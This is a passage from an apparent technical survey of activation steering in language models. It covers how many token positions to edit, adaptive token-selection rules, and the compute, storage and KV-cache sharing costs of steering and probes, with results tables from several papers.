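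Two extra runs would separate these explanations. In one, the researcher keeps the steered opening but recomputes the cache without the edit, so only the words can carry the effect. In the other, the researcher keeps the edited cache but forces the opening that the unsteered model would have written. *One Token Can Be Enough* discusses both explanations, but its experiments don't distinguish between them.

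### A vector that mostly picks the first word

A vector added after the final layer never reaches the cache, so it can influence later tokens only by changing which tokens the model chooses. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train such vectors to improve answers to maths problems.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one. Sinii and colleagues measured how the vector changed each token's probability at each position of the reply, and found the largest increase for "To" as the first token. They then appended "To" to every prompt and ran the model without the vector. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector.

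The softmax function helps explain why the effect is concentrated at the start. Raising a token's logit by 2 increases its probability to 45% if it started at 10%, but only to 0.07% if it started at 0.01%. "To" is a much more plausible token at the start of an answer than in the middle of an equation.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured first word was "Step", and the vector closed only a modest part of the gap. When the model always picked its most probable token, appending "Step" worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens, where steering isn't needed.

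In Qwen, the vector one layer lower raised accuracy more. Besides affecting the opening, it promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution" later in the reply, so not every layer's vector acts only through the first word.

### Reasons to keep steering

A longer reply can dilute attention to the edited position, just as a longer prompt can. If attention were spread evenly, position 17 would get 5.6% of it from the first generated token and 0.3% from the 300th. Real attention heads are more selective, but they may not keep attending to the edited position.

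Each new token is a chance to depart from the steered behaviour. Suppose steering stops once the text shows the behaviour, and the model then has a 1% chance of abandoning it at each token. Only about 5% of replies would keep the behaviour for 300 tokens without a break. If the chance were 0.01%, about 97% would. Refusals are probably close to the second case, since few texts that begin "Sorry, I cannot help" go on to give instructions. A mood or a writing style may be easier to lose.

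Correcting the model late leaves the wrong words in the text. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that can delete them. After each token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability that the answer is going wrong. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the method removes the last ten tokens and the model rewrites them with steering, which then continues for the rest of the reply. The steering strength is proportional to the estimated probability.

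These results are for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on TruthfulQA. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.50% |
| Same strength on all generated tokens | 76.11% |
| Full method | 80.56% |
| Full method without adaptive strength | 82.08% |
| Full method without backtracking | 62.11% |

Without backtracking, the method did worse than no steering. If an answer has already named Paris as the capital of the United States, steering the next few tokens towards truth can't remove "Paris" and may produce a sentence that contradicts itself.

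This result favours intervening early, but it doesn't support stopping early, because the method keeps steering after it backtracks and finds late errors only by checking every token. Adapting the steering strength raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark from 42.96% to 48.71%, but didn't help with written answers.

### When an edited token can stand in for a prompt token

A written instruction also keeps working without being repeated, because later tokens attend to it in the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* starts from this similarity and asks when changing an existing token has the same effect on attention as adding a new one.

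Take one attention head in one layer. For a query q, let a(i) = exp(q · k(i) / √d) be the weight of position i before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, where k(i) is the position's key and d is the number of dimensions in a key. Let x(i) be its value. The head outputs

Σ a(i) · x(i) / Σ a(i).

Adding a prompt token p after the last token n adds one term to each sum. Steering adds a vector r to the activation at n instead. The two outputs are equal if the edited token ends up with

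weight a(n) + a(p) and value [a(n) · x(n) + a(p) · x(p)] / [a(n) + a(p)].

The single-token matching theorem states that such an r exists if some direction z changes the edited token's attention score but not its value. The proof builds r in two steps:

1. Move the activation at n towards the activation at p by the fraction a(p) / [a(n) + a(p)]. This gives the right value.
2. Add whatever multiple of z gives the right weight. The value stays the same.

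If a(n) = 1 and a(p) = 3, the first step covers three quarters of the distance. The second step brings the total change in q · k(n) / √d to ln 4 (about 1.39), which raises the weight from 1 to 4.

A suitable z should be easy to find. A head typically compresses several thousand dimensions into a value with about a hundred, so many directions don't affect the value. The other assumptions are much stricter. The theorem holds the query and the rest of the context fixed, and it leaves out normalisation and position encoding. It also covers only one head, while a real layer applies the same r to all its heads, and an exact match for all of them may not exist. Since edits also change the activations in later layers, the theorem doesn't establish that steering can replace a prompt across a whole model.

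### Why more edited tokens make the match fragile

The vector r fits one query, but every new token has its own. If the query changes, the match will still hold if the change is orthogonal to both the difference between the keys of p and n and the shift that r causes in the key of n. With 128 dimensions per key, the query can therefore change in at least 126 dimensions without breaking the match.

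When several edited tokens all receive the same r, the query must also keep the relative weights of those tokens unchanged. Otherwise their average value changes, and a shared vector can't correct for that. For m prompt tokens and k edited tokens, the condition can rule out up to m + k directions. With one prompt token, five edited tokens leave at least 122 of the 128 dimensions free, but 127 edited tokens may leave none.

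Outside the safe set, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the set. The researchers checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention computation with normalisation and position encoding. The error grew with distance and tended to grow with the number of prompt or edited tokens.

This gives a reason to expect that longer steering behaves less like a fixed prompt, but it doesn't imply that longer steering controls the model less well. The behavioural experiments also use difference-in-means vectors instead of the theorem's r. The main text calls the two "highly correlated", but the appendix claims only partial alignment, so the theorem is more a motivation for those experiments than an explanation of their results.

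### One token, five tokens or the whole reply

Prefix Steering, the method tested in the experiments, edits k consecutive positions, starting at the final prompt token. With k = 1 it edits only that token, and with k = 5 it also edits the first four generated tokens. Full steering starts at the same token and also edits every generated token.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. They used both the usual edit, which adds a vector to the activation, and COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the steering direction without changing its length. A language model judged whether each reply showed the target behaviour.

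| Task | Target behaviour | Capability test | Prompting or steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No real help with a harmful request | MMLU-Pro | Steering gave stronger control |
| Sentiment | Clearly positive reply | MMLU-Pro | Prompting did well |
| Politeness | Clearly courteous reply | MMLU-Pro | Prompting did well |
| Boxed answer | Final answer in a LaTeX box | MATH-500 | Prompting did well |
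| Plain answer | Final answer in plain text | MATH-500 | Steering gave stronger control |

Across the models and tasks, editing one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, and MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Full steering still gave stronger control in some cases. Editing five tokens generally gave more control than editing one, but with some loss of accuracy.

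The researchers tested the duration and strength of safety steering in more detail in OLMo 3 7B. A short edit kept most of the effect of full steering, and extending it added a little control with a larger loss of accuracy. Increasing the strength partly made up for a shorter duration. Under full steering, increasing the strength added little safety and reduced accuracy a lot.

Gradually weakening the steering vector over the reply did not clearly work better than stopping it abruptly. The researchers tried linear decay, exponential decay and two rules that adapt the strength at each token. Some of these gave more control, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

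The comparison with prompting depends on the prompts, which were short. The safety prompt just told the model to respond safely, refuse harmful requests and give no harmful assistance, so a better one might close the gap with steering. The researchers suggest that the instruction to give plain answers has to overcome the models' tendency to box mathematical results.

The search for settings was also coarse. The researchers tried the added vector only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length, so they would have missed the best strength for full steering if it was 0.3. They also chose among nine layers using only 50 tuning examples, which gives each success rate a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. COAST, which has a finer range of settings, shows a similar overall pattern, so the gaps in the grid are less likely to explain the result.

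### Trading duration for strength

A further result in the same paper makes the trade between duration and strength exact for one head. Adding a vector at a set S of positions with strength λ changes the head's output by about as much as adding it at a single position j with strength

β = λ · (total attention on S) / (attention on j).

If two positions get a quarter and three quarters of the attention, editing only the first requires four times the strength needed when editing both. If 128 positions get equal attention and λ is 0.1, a single edit needs a strength of 12.8. The formula is exact only if the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged. In a test with 128 edited tokens, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of the strengths tried.

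But one fixed strength can't match full steering throughout a reply, because S keeps growing. With equal attention, β is 10λ when S contains 10 tokens and 300λ when it contains 300. A close match may also be undesirable, since it could reproduce the damage from full steering.

### A format that appears after the reasoning

The two formatting tasks are the hardest test of persistence because the model may write up to 4,096 tokens and the behaviour appears only in the last line. Short edits still influenced the format of that line.

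The vector for these tasks is the difference between activations at the last prompt token with and without a formatting instruction. Adding it restores part of the instruction's effect on the activations at that token. The reasoning is probably much the same whichever format the answer takes, so the effect more likely reaches the answer through the cache than through the generated text, unless the model mentions the format early in its reply.

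Yu and colleagues got less consistent results when they edited the last prompt token and let models reason before assigning blame. Unlike a formatting choice, which can stay fixed until the end of the response, a verdict may depend on everything the model writes before reaching it.

### Steering a random half of the tokens

Steering can be intermittent. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token independently with probability p. They also tried a block version, in which one random choice per text determined whether they steered all of the first 32 or 64 prompt tokens or none of them.

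The experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness. The steering direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. Classifiers scored the text for toxicity or emotion.

In Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from full steering. For both emotions, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. Random steering outperformed prompting at some value of p in five of the six combinations of model and target, all except sadness in Gemma. For toxicity in Gemma, repetition and perplexity both rose with p. Higher perplexity means that a text is more surprising to a language model, and usually that it is less fluent.

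Eshraghi and colleagues set the strength once, for full steering, and kept it for every p, so some of the skipped edits may have been redundant only because the total steering was stronger than necessary. Full steering at half the strength would be a useful control. When they tuned the strength for fear, the best value rose as p fell, as the attention formula would suggest.

For fear in Llama, editing random tokens had about twice the effect of editing the 32-token block at p = 0.5. This is weak evidence about whether early edits are enough, because half of the texts in the block version receive no edit, which roughly halves the average gain compared with p = 1. The block is also at the start of the prompt rather than the end.

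### Steering the tokens that need it

If only some tokens receive the vector, a rule can choose them by their activations. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules on the same two models and three targets, with the same budget p, the share of tokens that a rule may steer.

Their simpler rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each token's activation already points in the wanted direction and steers the tokens that score below a threshold. The researchers adjust the threshold until the rule uses the full budget.

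The other rule, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also considers recent tokens. Let e(t) be how far the current token falls short of a target value. CLABS keeps a running average of the shortfall,

ē(t) = 0.8 · ē(t−1) + 0.2 · e(t),

and steers the token with probability

p₀ + 1.0 · e(t) + 0.2 · ē(t), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The constant p₀ sets the overall amount of steering. The average covers roughly the last five tokens, so a sustained drift leads to more steering than a single unusual token. With these settings the difference is modest, since a constant shortfall raises the probability by 1.2 times its size and one that alternates in sign raises it by about 1.02 times.

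When the fewest tokens were steered, CFP and CLABS changed behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or by rules based on the model's uncertainty. With a moderate number of tokens steered, CLABS kept 89 to 92% of the effect that steering every token had on the emotions. An ablation on toxicity in Gemma, with half the tokens steered, separates the effects of CLABS's parts.

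| What determines the probability | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| A constant | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Recent average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Most of the gain comes from looking at the current token. Adding the recent average increases the reduction by 0.03, but each figure has a standard deviation of 0.02 over three seeds.

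Eshraghi and colleagues also steered the models while they followed ordinary instructions. The table gives perplexity at p = 0.5 and, in brackets, how often GPT-5 mini preferred the steered reply to an unsteered one.

| Method | Gemma, less toxic | Gemma, fear | Llama, less toxic | Llama, sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Prompting | 23.5 (42.4%) | 24.1 (50.3%) | 21.9 (44.3%) | 22.0 (50.1%) |
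| Every token | 41.2 (43.2%) | 48.6 (38.4%) | 36.9 (43.1%) | 40.3 (39.0%) |
| Random half | 30.2 (50.1%) | 33.1 (40.7%) | 27.8 (50.6%) | 30.2 (42.4%) |
| CFP | 24.5 (57.1%) | 27.1 (46.9%) | 22.8 (57.0%) | 24.6 (47.5%) |
| CLABS | 23.9 (56.2%) | 25.4 (44.6%) | 22.3 (56.3%) | 23.6 (47.1%) |

Steering reduces fluency much less when tokens are chosen by their activations than when they are chosen at random. CLABS has slightly lower perplexity than CFP in every column, but the judge slightly preferred CFP.

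CFP and the random rule edit the same number of tokens, but CFP makes larger edits because it picks tokens with high projections on the steering direction. After each edit, the method limits the projection to between 0 and 40. For toxicity in Gemma, the vector has a strength of −35, which would push projections of 30 and 5 below 0. The limit stops both at 0, so the first moves by 30 and the second by only 5, ignoring a further correction for length. The larger edits may explain part of CFP's stronger effect, but not its better fluency.

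The analysis of CLABS includes a simple model of fading, in which one edit raises the next token's alignment by g, the one after by φ · g, then φ² · g, and so on, with φ below 1. If φ were 0.8, about a tenth of the initial effect would remain ten tokens later. With this fading and the settings above, the feedback is stable as long as g is no larger than φ. But the fading is assumed, not measured, and it can't describe a refusal that persists once "Sorry" has been generated. It also implies that every way of distributing the same budget has about the same average effect, which the experiments contradict.

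### Where one edit is enough

The evidence that a single edit is enough is strongest for refusing harmful requests and for setting the format of a final answer. For positive or polite replies, steering one to five tokens often worked in tests limited to 512 tokens, although a plain instruction also did well.

For toxicity, fear and sadness, the experiments support steering fewer tokens, but not only one. Even a 10% budget allows about 13 edits in a 128-token continuation. Neither study of these targets tested using the whole budget at the start of the reply, so they don't show whether that would work as well as spreading the edits throughout. For truthfulness, the backtracking results concern steering that continues once it has begun. A reply that makes a new factual claim in every sentence also gives the model many chances to make an error.

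*One Token Can Be Enough* lists longer replies and tasks that need control at several stages as open questions. Conversations with several turns raise a similar question, because each turn has a new final prompt token where a researcher could apply the edit again.

A researcher can check whether the effect persists by scoring the first, middle and last thirds of each reply separately, for k = 1, k = 5 and full steering. If the behaviour returns to its unsteered level in the last third, the edit needs to last longer or be repeated. For a behaviour that appears only at the end, such as an answer format, the test replies need to be as long as the real ones.

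## What does using all positions cost?

Reading or editing every position takes very little computation compared with running the model. Storing the activations, training vectors through many positions, and serving steered and unsteered requests from the same cache are more demanding. The calculations here are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

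### The forward pass

The model can't compute the last token's vector without also computing vectors for the earlier tokens. Attention in layer 14 uses keys and values from every position, which are computed from each position's vector after layer 13. Reading only the last position after layer 14 therefore still requires running the first 13 layers at every position and computing layer 14's keys and values there.

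At the earlier positions, a researcher can skip only the rest of layer 14, which is about 96% of that layer's matrix arithmetic. This saves about 7% of the computation in a run that stops after layer 14. Skipping the same part of layer 31 saves about 3% of a run that stops there. Stopping after layer 14 saves much more, because it skips 18 of the 32 layers, but it saves the same amount whether the researcher reads one position or all of them. If the model also has to write a reply, every layer has to run.

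### Storing the activations

At two bytes per number, one vector takes 8,192 bytes. These are the totals for 10,000 texts of 400 tokens.

| Saved for each text | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 tokens | 33 GB | 1,049 GB |
| Last 16 tokens | 1.3 GB | 42 GB |
| Last 4 tokens | 328 MB | 10.5 GB |
| Last token | 82 MB | 2.6 GB |
| Mean of all tokens | 82 MB | 2.6 GB |

The mean activation over a whole text takes no more space than the activation at its last token, as long as the researcher averages before saving. A difference in means needs even less space, because it requires only one running sum and one count for each class. The within-class covariance, which corrects a probe direction for noise, takes about 67 MB per layer at four bytes per number, however many tokens go into it.

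An attention probe needs every token's vector because its weights change at each training step. Logistic regression on single tokens also needs them all because it passes over the data many times. If the vectors aren't stored, the model has to be rerun on every pass, which takes about 6.4 trillion operations per text. Saving only the last 16 vectors and the overall mean takes 1.4 GB per layer and is enough to compare most of the candidate windows.

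Storage grows fastest when a probe also reads many layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained classifiers that read every token at every layer, mainly in Llama 3.2 3B. A 512-token prompt in that model yields about 91 MB of activations, so 10,000 such prompts would fill 912 GB. To save GPU memory, they optionally computed the activations once and stored them before training, but large batches of longer inputs still exceeded memory limits. They recommend restricting access to stored activations and deleting them soon, because they can contain sensitive information from the prompts.

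### Running a probe or adding a vector

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, or about 16 billion operations per token for this model. A dot product takes two operations per dimension.

| Step | Operations per token | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,192 | 1 in 2 million |
| Adding a scaled vector at one layer | 8,192 | 1 in 2 million |
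| Attention probe with 1 head | 16,384 | 1 in 1 million |
| Attention probe with 8 heads | 131,072 | 1 in 122,000 |

Each attention head in the probe computes two dot products for each token, one with its query and one with its scoring direction. Running the eight-head probe on all 400 tokens of a text takes 52 million operations, or 0.3% of the operations the model uses to process one token.

Steering at fewer positions saves equally little. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) reports that editing a few prompt tokens has 37 times less computational overhead than editing the whole prompt and reply. Editing 4 tokens instead of 148 would give the same ratio, but in an 8-billion-parameter model it would save only about 1.2 million operations out of 2.4 trillion.

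### Measured speeds

Real systems slow down more than you would expect from these counts, because a GPU also has to start each small operation and fetch its data from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

EasySteer is a steering tool built on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured its speed on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. They added vectors at every position during generation, and set the vectors to zero so that steering could not change the length of the replies. The table gives tokens per second for many requests at once.

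| Steering | Up to 128 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 9,194 (−10.3%) | 7,244 (−4.2%) |
| All 28 layers | 8,991 (−12.3%) | 7,074 (−6.5%) |
| Three vectors in all layers | 8,307 (−18.9%) | 6,854 (−9.4%) |

Steering 28 layers instead of one adds only about two percentage points to the loss, so most of the loss seems to be a fixed overhead from having steering switched on. Xu and colleagues did not vary the number of positions. If the overhead remains when the software edits only one token, a smaller k would save very little time.

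The choice of software matters far more. On the longer texts with all layers steered, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two tools that don't use vLLM.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) shows that engineers can avoid much of the remaining slowdown. Serving programs record the GPU operations of a forward pass as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays without waiting for the CPU to issue each operation. Research tools such as NNsight and TransformerLens run their own code between the layers, which breaks the recording. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering one layer increased the time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. With OrigaMI, which puts the edit inside the recording, the increase was 1.2%.

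*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* reports about 10 milliseconds per token without steering or with a single edit to the cache, and about 15 with steering at every step. The extra 5 milliseconds per token would add 1.5 seconds to a 300-token reply. Adding the steering vectors can't account for all of that time, and a better implementation could probably remove most of the difference.

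Some probes require a lot of computation even in fast software. For example, a probe that reads features from a sparse autoencoder has to multiply each activation by a very large matrix. Blum and colleagues found that autoencoders on five layers increased the average time between tokens by 13.5 to 42.8%. The computation grows with the number of positions read, because each token needs its own multiplication.

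### A classifier that reads every token and layer

Meyoyan and Del Corro's classifier first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layers' vectors and applies a linear classifier. They tried three ways of combining:

- Pooling takes the mean or maximum and adds almost no parameters.
- Scoring attention learns one weighting direction per layer and another for combining the layers, about 100,000 parameters in all.
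- Multi-head self-attention lets the tokens exchange information before pooling, and has about 35 million parameters.

The table compares the cost with that of a separate guard model, which checks each prompt before the main model answers. The comparison used 2,000 prompts of up to 512 tokens.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
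| With scoring attention | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With multi-head self-attention | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The self-attention version adds about 1% to the number of operations but 52% to the time, probably because it runs 30 small attention modules. The 52% is also large because the model generated only one token per prompt. If the probe checks only the prompt, it adds the extra 14 milliseconds once, which would be 0.7% of a two-second reply.

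Reading all positions was not always worth even this small overhead. On WildGuardMix, a benchmark of harmful and harmless prompts, pooling over all tokens and layers reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82.8. A classifier on the logits for the first reply token, which come from the last prompt position alone, reached 83.8. Scoring attention reached 86.0 and self-attention 88.6, so using all positions beat the logit classifier only with learned weights.

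### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

A monitor can score a growing text without saving its activations. For a mean, it keeps the sum of the token scores and their number. For a decaying average, it keeps one number and updates it with

e(t) = α · s(t) + (1 − α) · e(t−1),

where s(t) = w · h(t) is the new token's score.

The softmax weights of an attention probe seem to need the whole text, because they have to add up to 1. But three running numbers are enough. Let u(t) = q · h(t) be the token's query score. The monitor keeps the highest query score so far (M), the sum of the weights (Z) and the weighted sum of the token scores (N). For each new token it computes

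M′ = max(M, u(t))

Z′ = Z · exp(M − M′) + exp(u(t) − M′)

N′ = N · exp(M − M′) + exp(u(t) − M′) · s(t).

The probe's score is N′/Z′. Subtracting the highest query score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to represent, and doesn't change the result, because it cancels in the ratio. FlashAttention, the standard fast method for computing attention, uses the same running maximum and sum to process a long text in blocks.

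Suppose three tokens have query scores of 0, 2 and 1 and token scores of 1, 6 and 0. After the first token, M = 0, Z = 1 and N = 1. The second token raises M to 2, so we multiply the old sums by e⁻², or 0.135, then add 1 to Z and 6 to N, giving Z = 1.135 and N = 6.135. The third token adds e⁻¹, or 0.368, to Z and nothing to N, because its token score is 0. The final score is 6.135 / 1.503 = 4.08, the same as if we had computed all the weights at the end.

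An eight-head probe needs to store 24 such numbers, or 96 bytes, for a text of any length, whereas saving one layer's vectors for a 900,000-token prompt would take 7.4 GB. Taking the maximum token score requires storing one number, and attention over rolling windows of ten tokens requires the query and token scores of the last ten tokens. Meyoyan and Del Corro's self-attention version is an exception, because each new token can change the outputs at all earlier tokens.

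The same method reduces how much data has to leave the GPU. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in whose settings determine which layers and token positions to capture, and advises capturing as little as possible. For a 1,000-token prompt, the vectors from 32 layers take up 262 MB for all tokens and 262 KB for the last token alone. If the probe runs on the GPU, only its score has to be copied.

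### Sharing the prompt cache

Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions, and the service can process these once and reuse their keys and values. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes repeating this work as the largest avoidable use of compute when many requests share the start of a prompt.

*Building py-kvcache* (2026) gives the size of the cache:

bytes per token = layers × 2 × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

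For Llama 3.1 8B, the key-value cache takes about 131 KB per token (32 layers × 2 for keys and values × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions per head × 2 bytes). Caching shared instructions of 2,000 tokens takes 262 MB, and processing them takes about 32 trillion operations.

If a researcher edits every prompt token after layer 14, the cached keys and values in layers 15 to 32 change, so steered and unsteered requests can't share them. The lower layers' entries stay valid, but the model can't resume at layer 15 because the cache doesn't contain the residual stream, so the service has to process the whole prompt again.

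Requests with the same vector, layer and strength can share a cache, so it has to be computed only once for each combination. Using one setting for all users adds almost no computation or memory. With a hundred different settings, the caches for the 2,000 tokens take 26 GB instead of 262 MB.

Editing only the last prompt token avoids nearly all of this. As *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains, cached entries never depend on later tokens, so everything before the edit remains valid for both kinds of request. vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and each setting needs its own copy only from the first edited block onward. One block takes up 2.1 MB. Steering that starts at the last prompt token and continues through the reply has the same advantage, because how much of the cache can be shared depends on where the edit starts, not on how many tokens it covers.

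Current software can mix up steered and unsteered cache entries. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), vLLM identifies a block by a hash of its tokens, the previous block's hash and optional extra keys. Steering doesn't change the tokens, so without an extra key, an unsteered request could receive steered entries, or a steered request could receive ordinary ones and lose part of its edit. Adding a different key for each steering setting, such as vLLM's cache salt, prevents this. But if the key applies from the first block, it also stops requests with different settings from sharing blocks they otherwise could have.

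*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) solves the corresponding problem for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a service can switch on. If an adapter becomes active only late in the prompt, it and the base model can reuse each other's cached blocks for the earlier tokens. Steering software could treat a late edit the same way. OrigaMI can't yet apply different interventions to requests that share a cached prefix.

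Steering can also fail during long replies. If the server runs out of memory, it may delete part of the cache and recompute it later. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that its steering code does not reapply the edit during this recomputation, so the recomputed tokens are not steered and no error message appears.

Caching also affects probes that average over the whole prompt. When the service reuses cached instructions, it doesn't recompute their residual stream vectors, so the probe can't include them in its average. The service can save the probe's running sums with the cached blocks, or the researcher can leave the shared instructions out of the average. A probe that reads only the last token doesn't have this problem.

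### Training and searching

Optimising a vector by gradient descent takes more compute and memory when the vector is applied at more positions. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, the target reply has 100, and the researcher trains a vector that is applied after layer 14. If the vector is applied only at the last prompt token, the activations at earlier positions don't depend on it, so the gradient passes through at most 101 positions in layers 15 to 32. If it is applied to the whole prompt, the gradient passes through 2,100. The backward pass then takes about 19 trillion operations per example instead of 0.9 trillion, and activation memory grows by a similar factor.

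A separate vector for each position also needs more data. One vector has 4,096 numbers to learn, and 400 vectors have 1.6 million. Bao and colleagues trained on 72 examples per concept, far too few to learn that many numbers reliably. A 40-token prompt also has no position 250, so it is unclear how to use the vector for that position.

Searching for good steering settings can take more compute than fitting the vector. Five read windows, 32 layers and five strengths give 800 combinations. Testing each with 100 replies of 100 tokens means generating 8 million tokens, twice as many as the 10,000 texts contain. A complete search is impossible if the position can differ between layers. Searching for good probe settings takes much less compute, because the same saved activations can be reused for every window.

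Bao and colleagues reduce the search for a steering strength by training the strength together with the direction. Choosing a strength after training requires hundreds of sampled replies for each vector. Their method instead needs one round of tuning for each layer of a model, and can then reuse the same training settings for new concepts.

### Which costs justify a small k?

Storage is a good reason to keep k small when training a probe on single tokens or with learned weights, but it is not a reason to prefer the last token to a mean. In either case, scoring more positions takes too few extra operations to matter.

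For steering, a late edit is worth choosing when many different settings share a long prompt, and a small k noticeably reduces computation when gradients have to pass through the edited positions. The damage that extra edits do to the replies can matter more than the computation. Bao and colleagues measured this damage by training vectors that make a model mention a given concept while following an unrelated instruction. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

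| Edit positions | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Last 4 prompt tokens | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First 2 and last 2 prompt tokens | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Editing the whole prompt produced the most mentions of the concept in all three models but also the lowest overall scores in the table. Each score is the best from a grid of training settings, which raises every score somewhat. The prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens were a fifth to a third of the prompt.

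The loss of ability was much larger on maths problems. Gemma 2 9B solved 93% of them without steering, 68.4% with vectors on four prompt tokens, and 8.6% with vectors on the whole prompt and reply. But the prompts there were about 1,000 tokens long, and the four-token edit also steered less well, scoring 0.49 overall compared with 0.64. In Qwen2.5 32B, the four-token edit was better on both measures. A small k protects the model's other abilities, but it may weaken the steering in a smaller model with long prompts.
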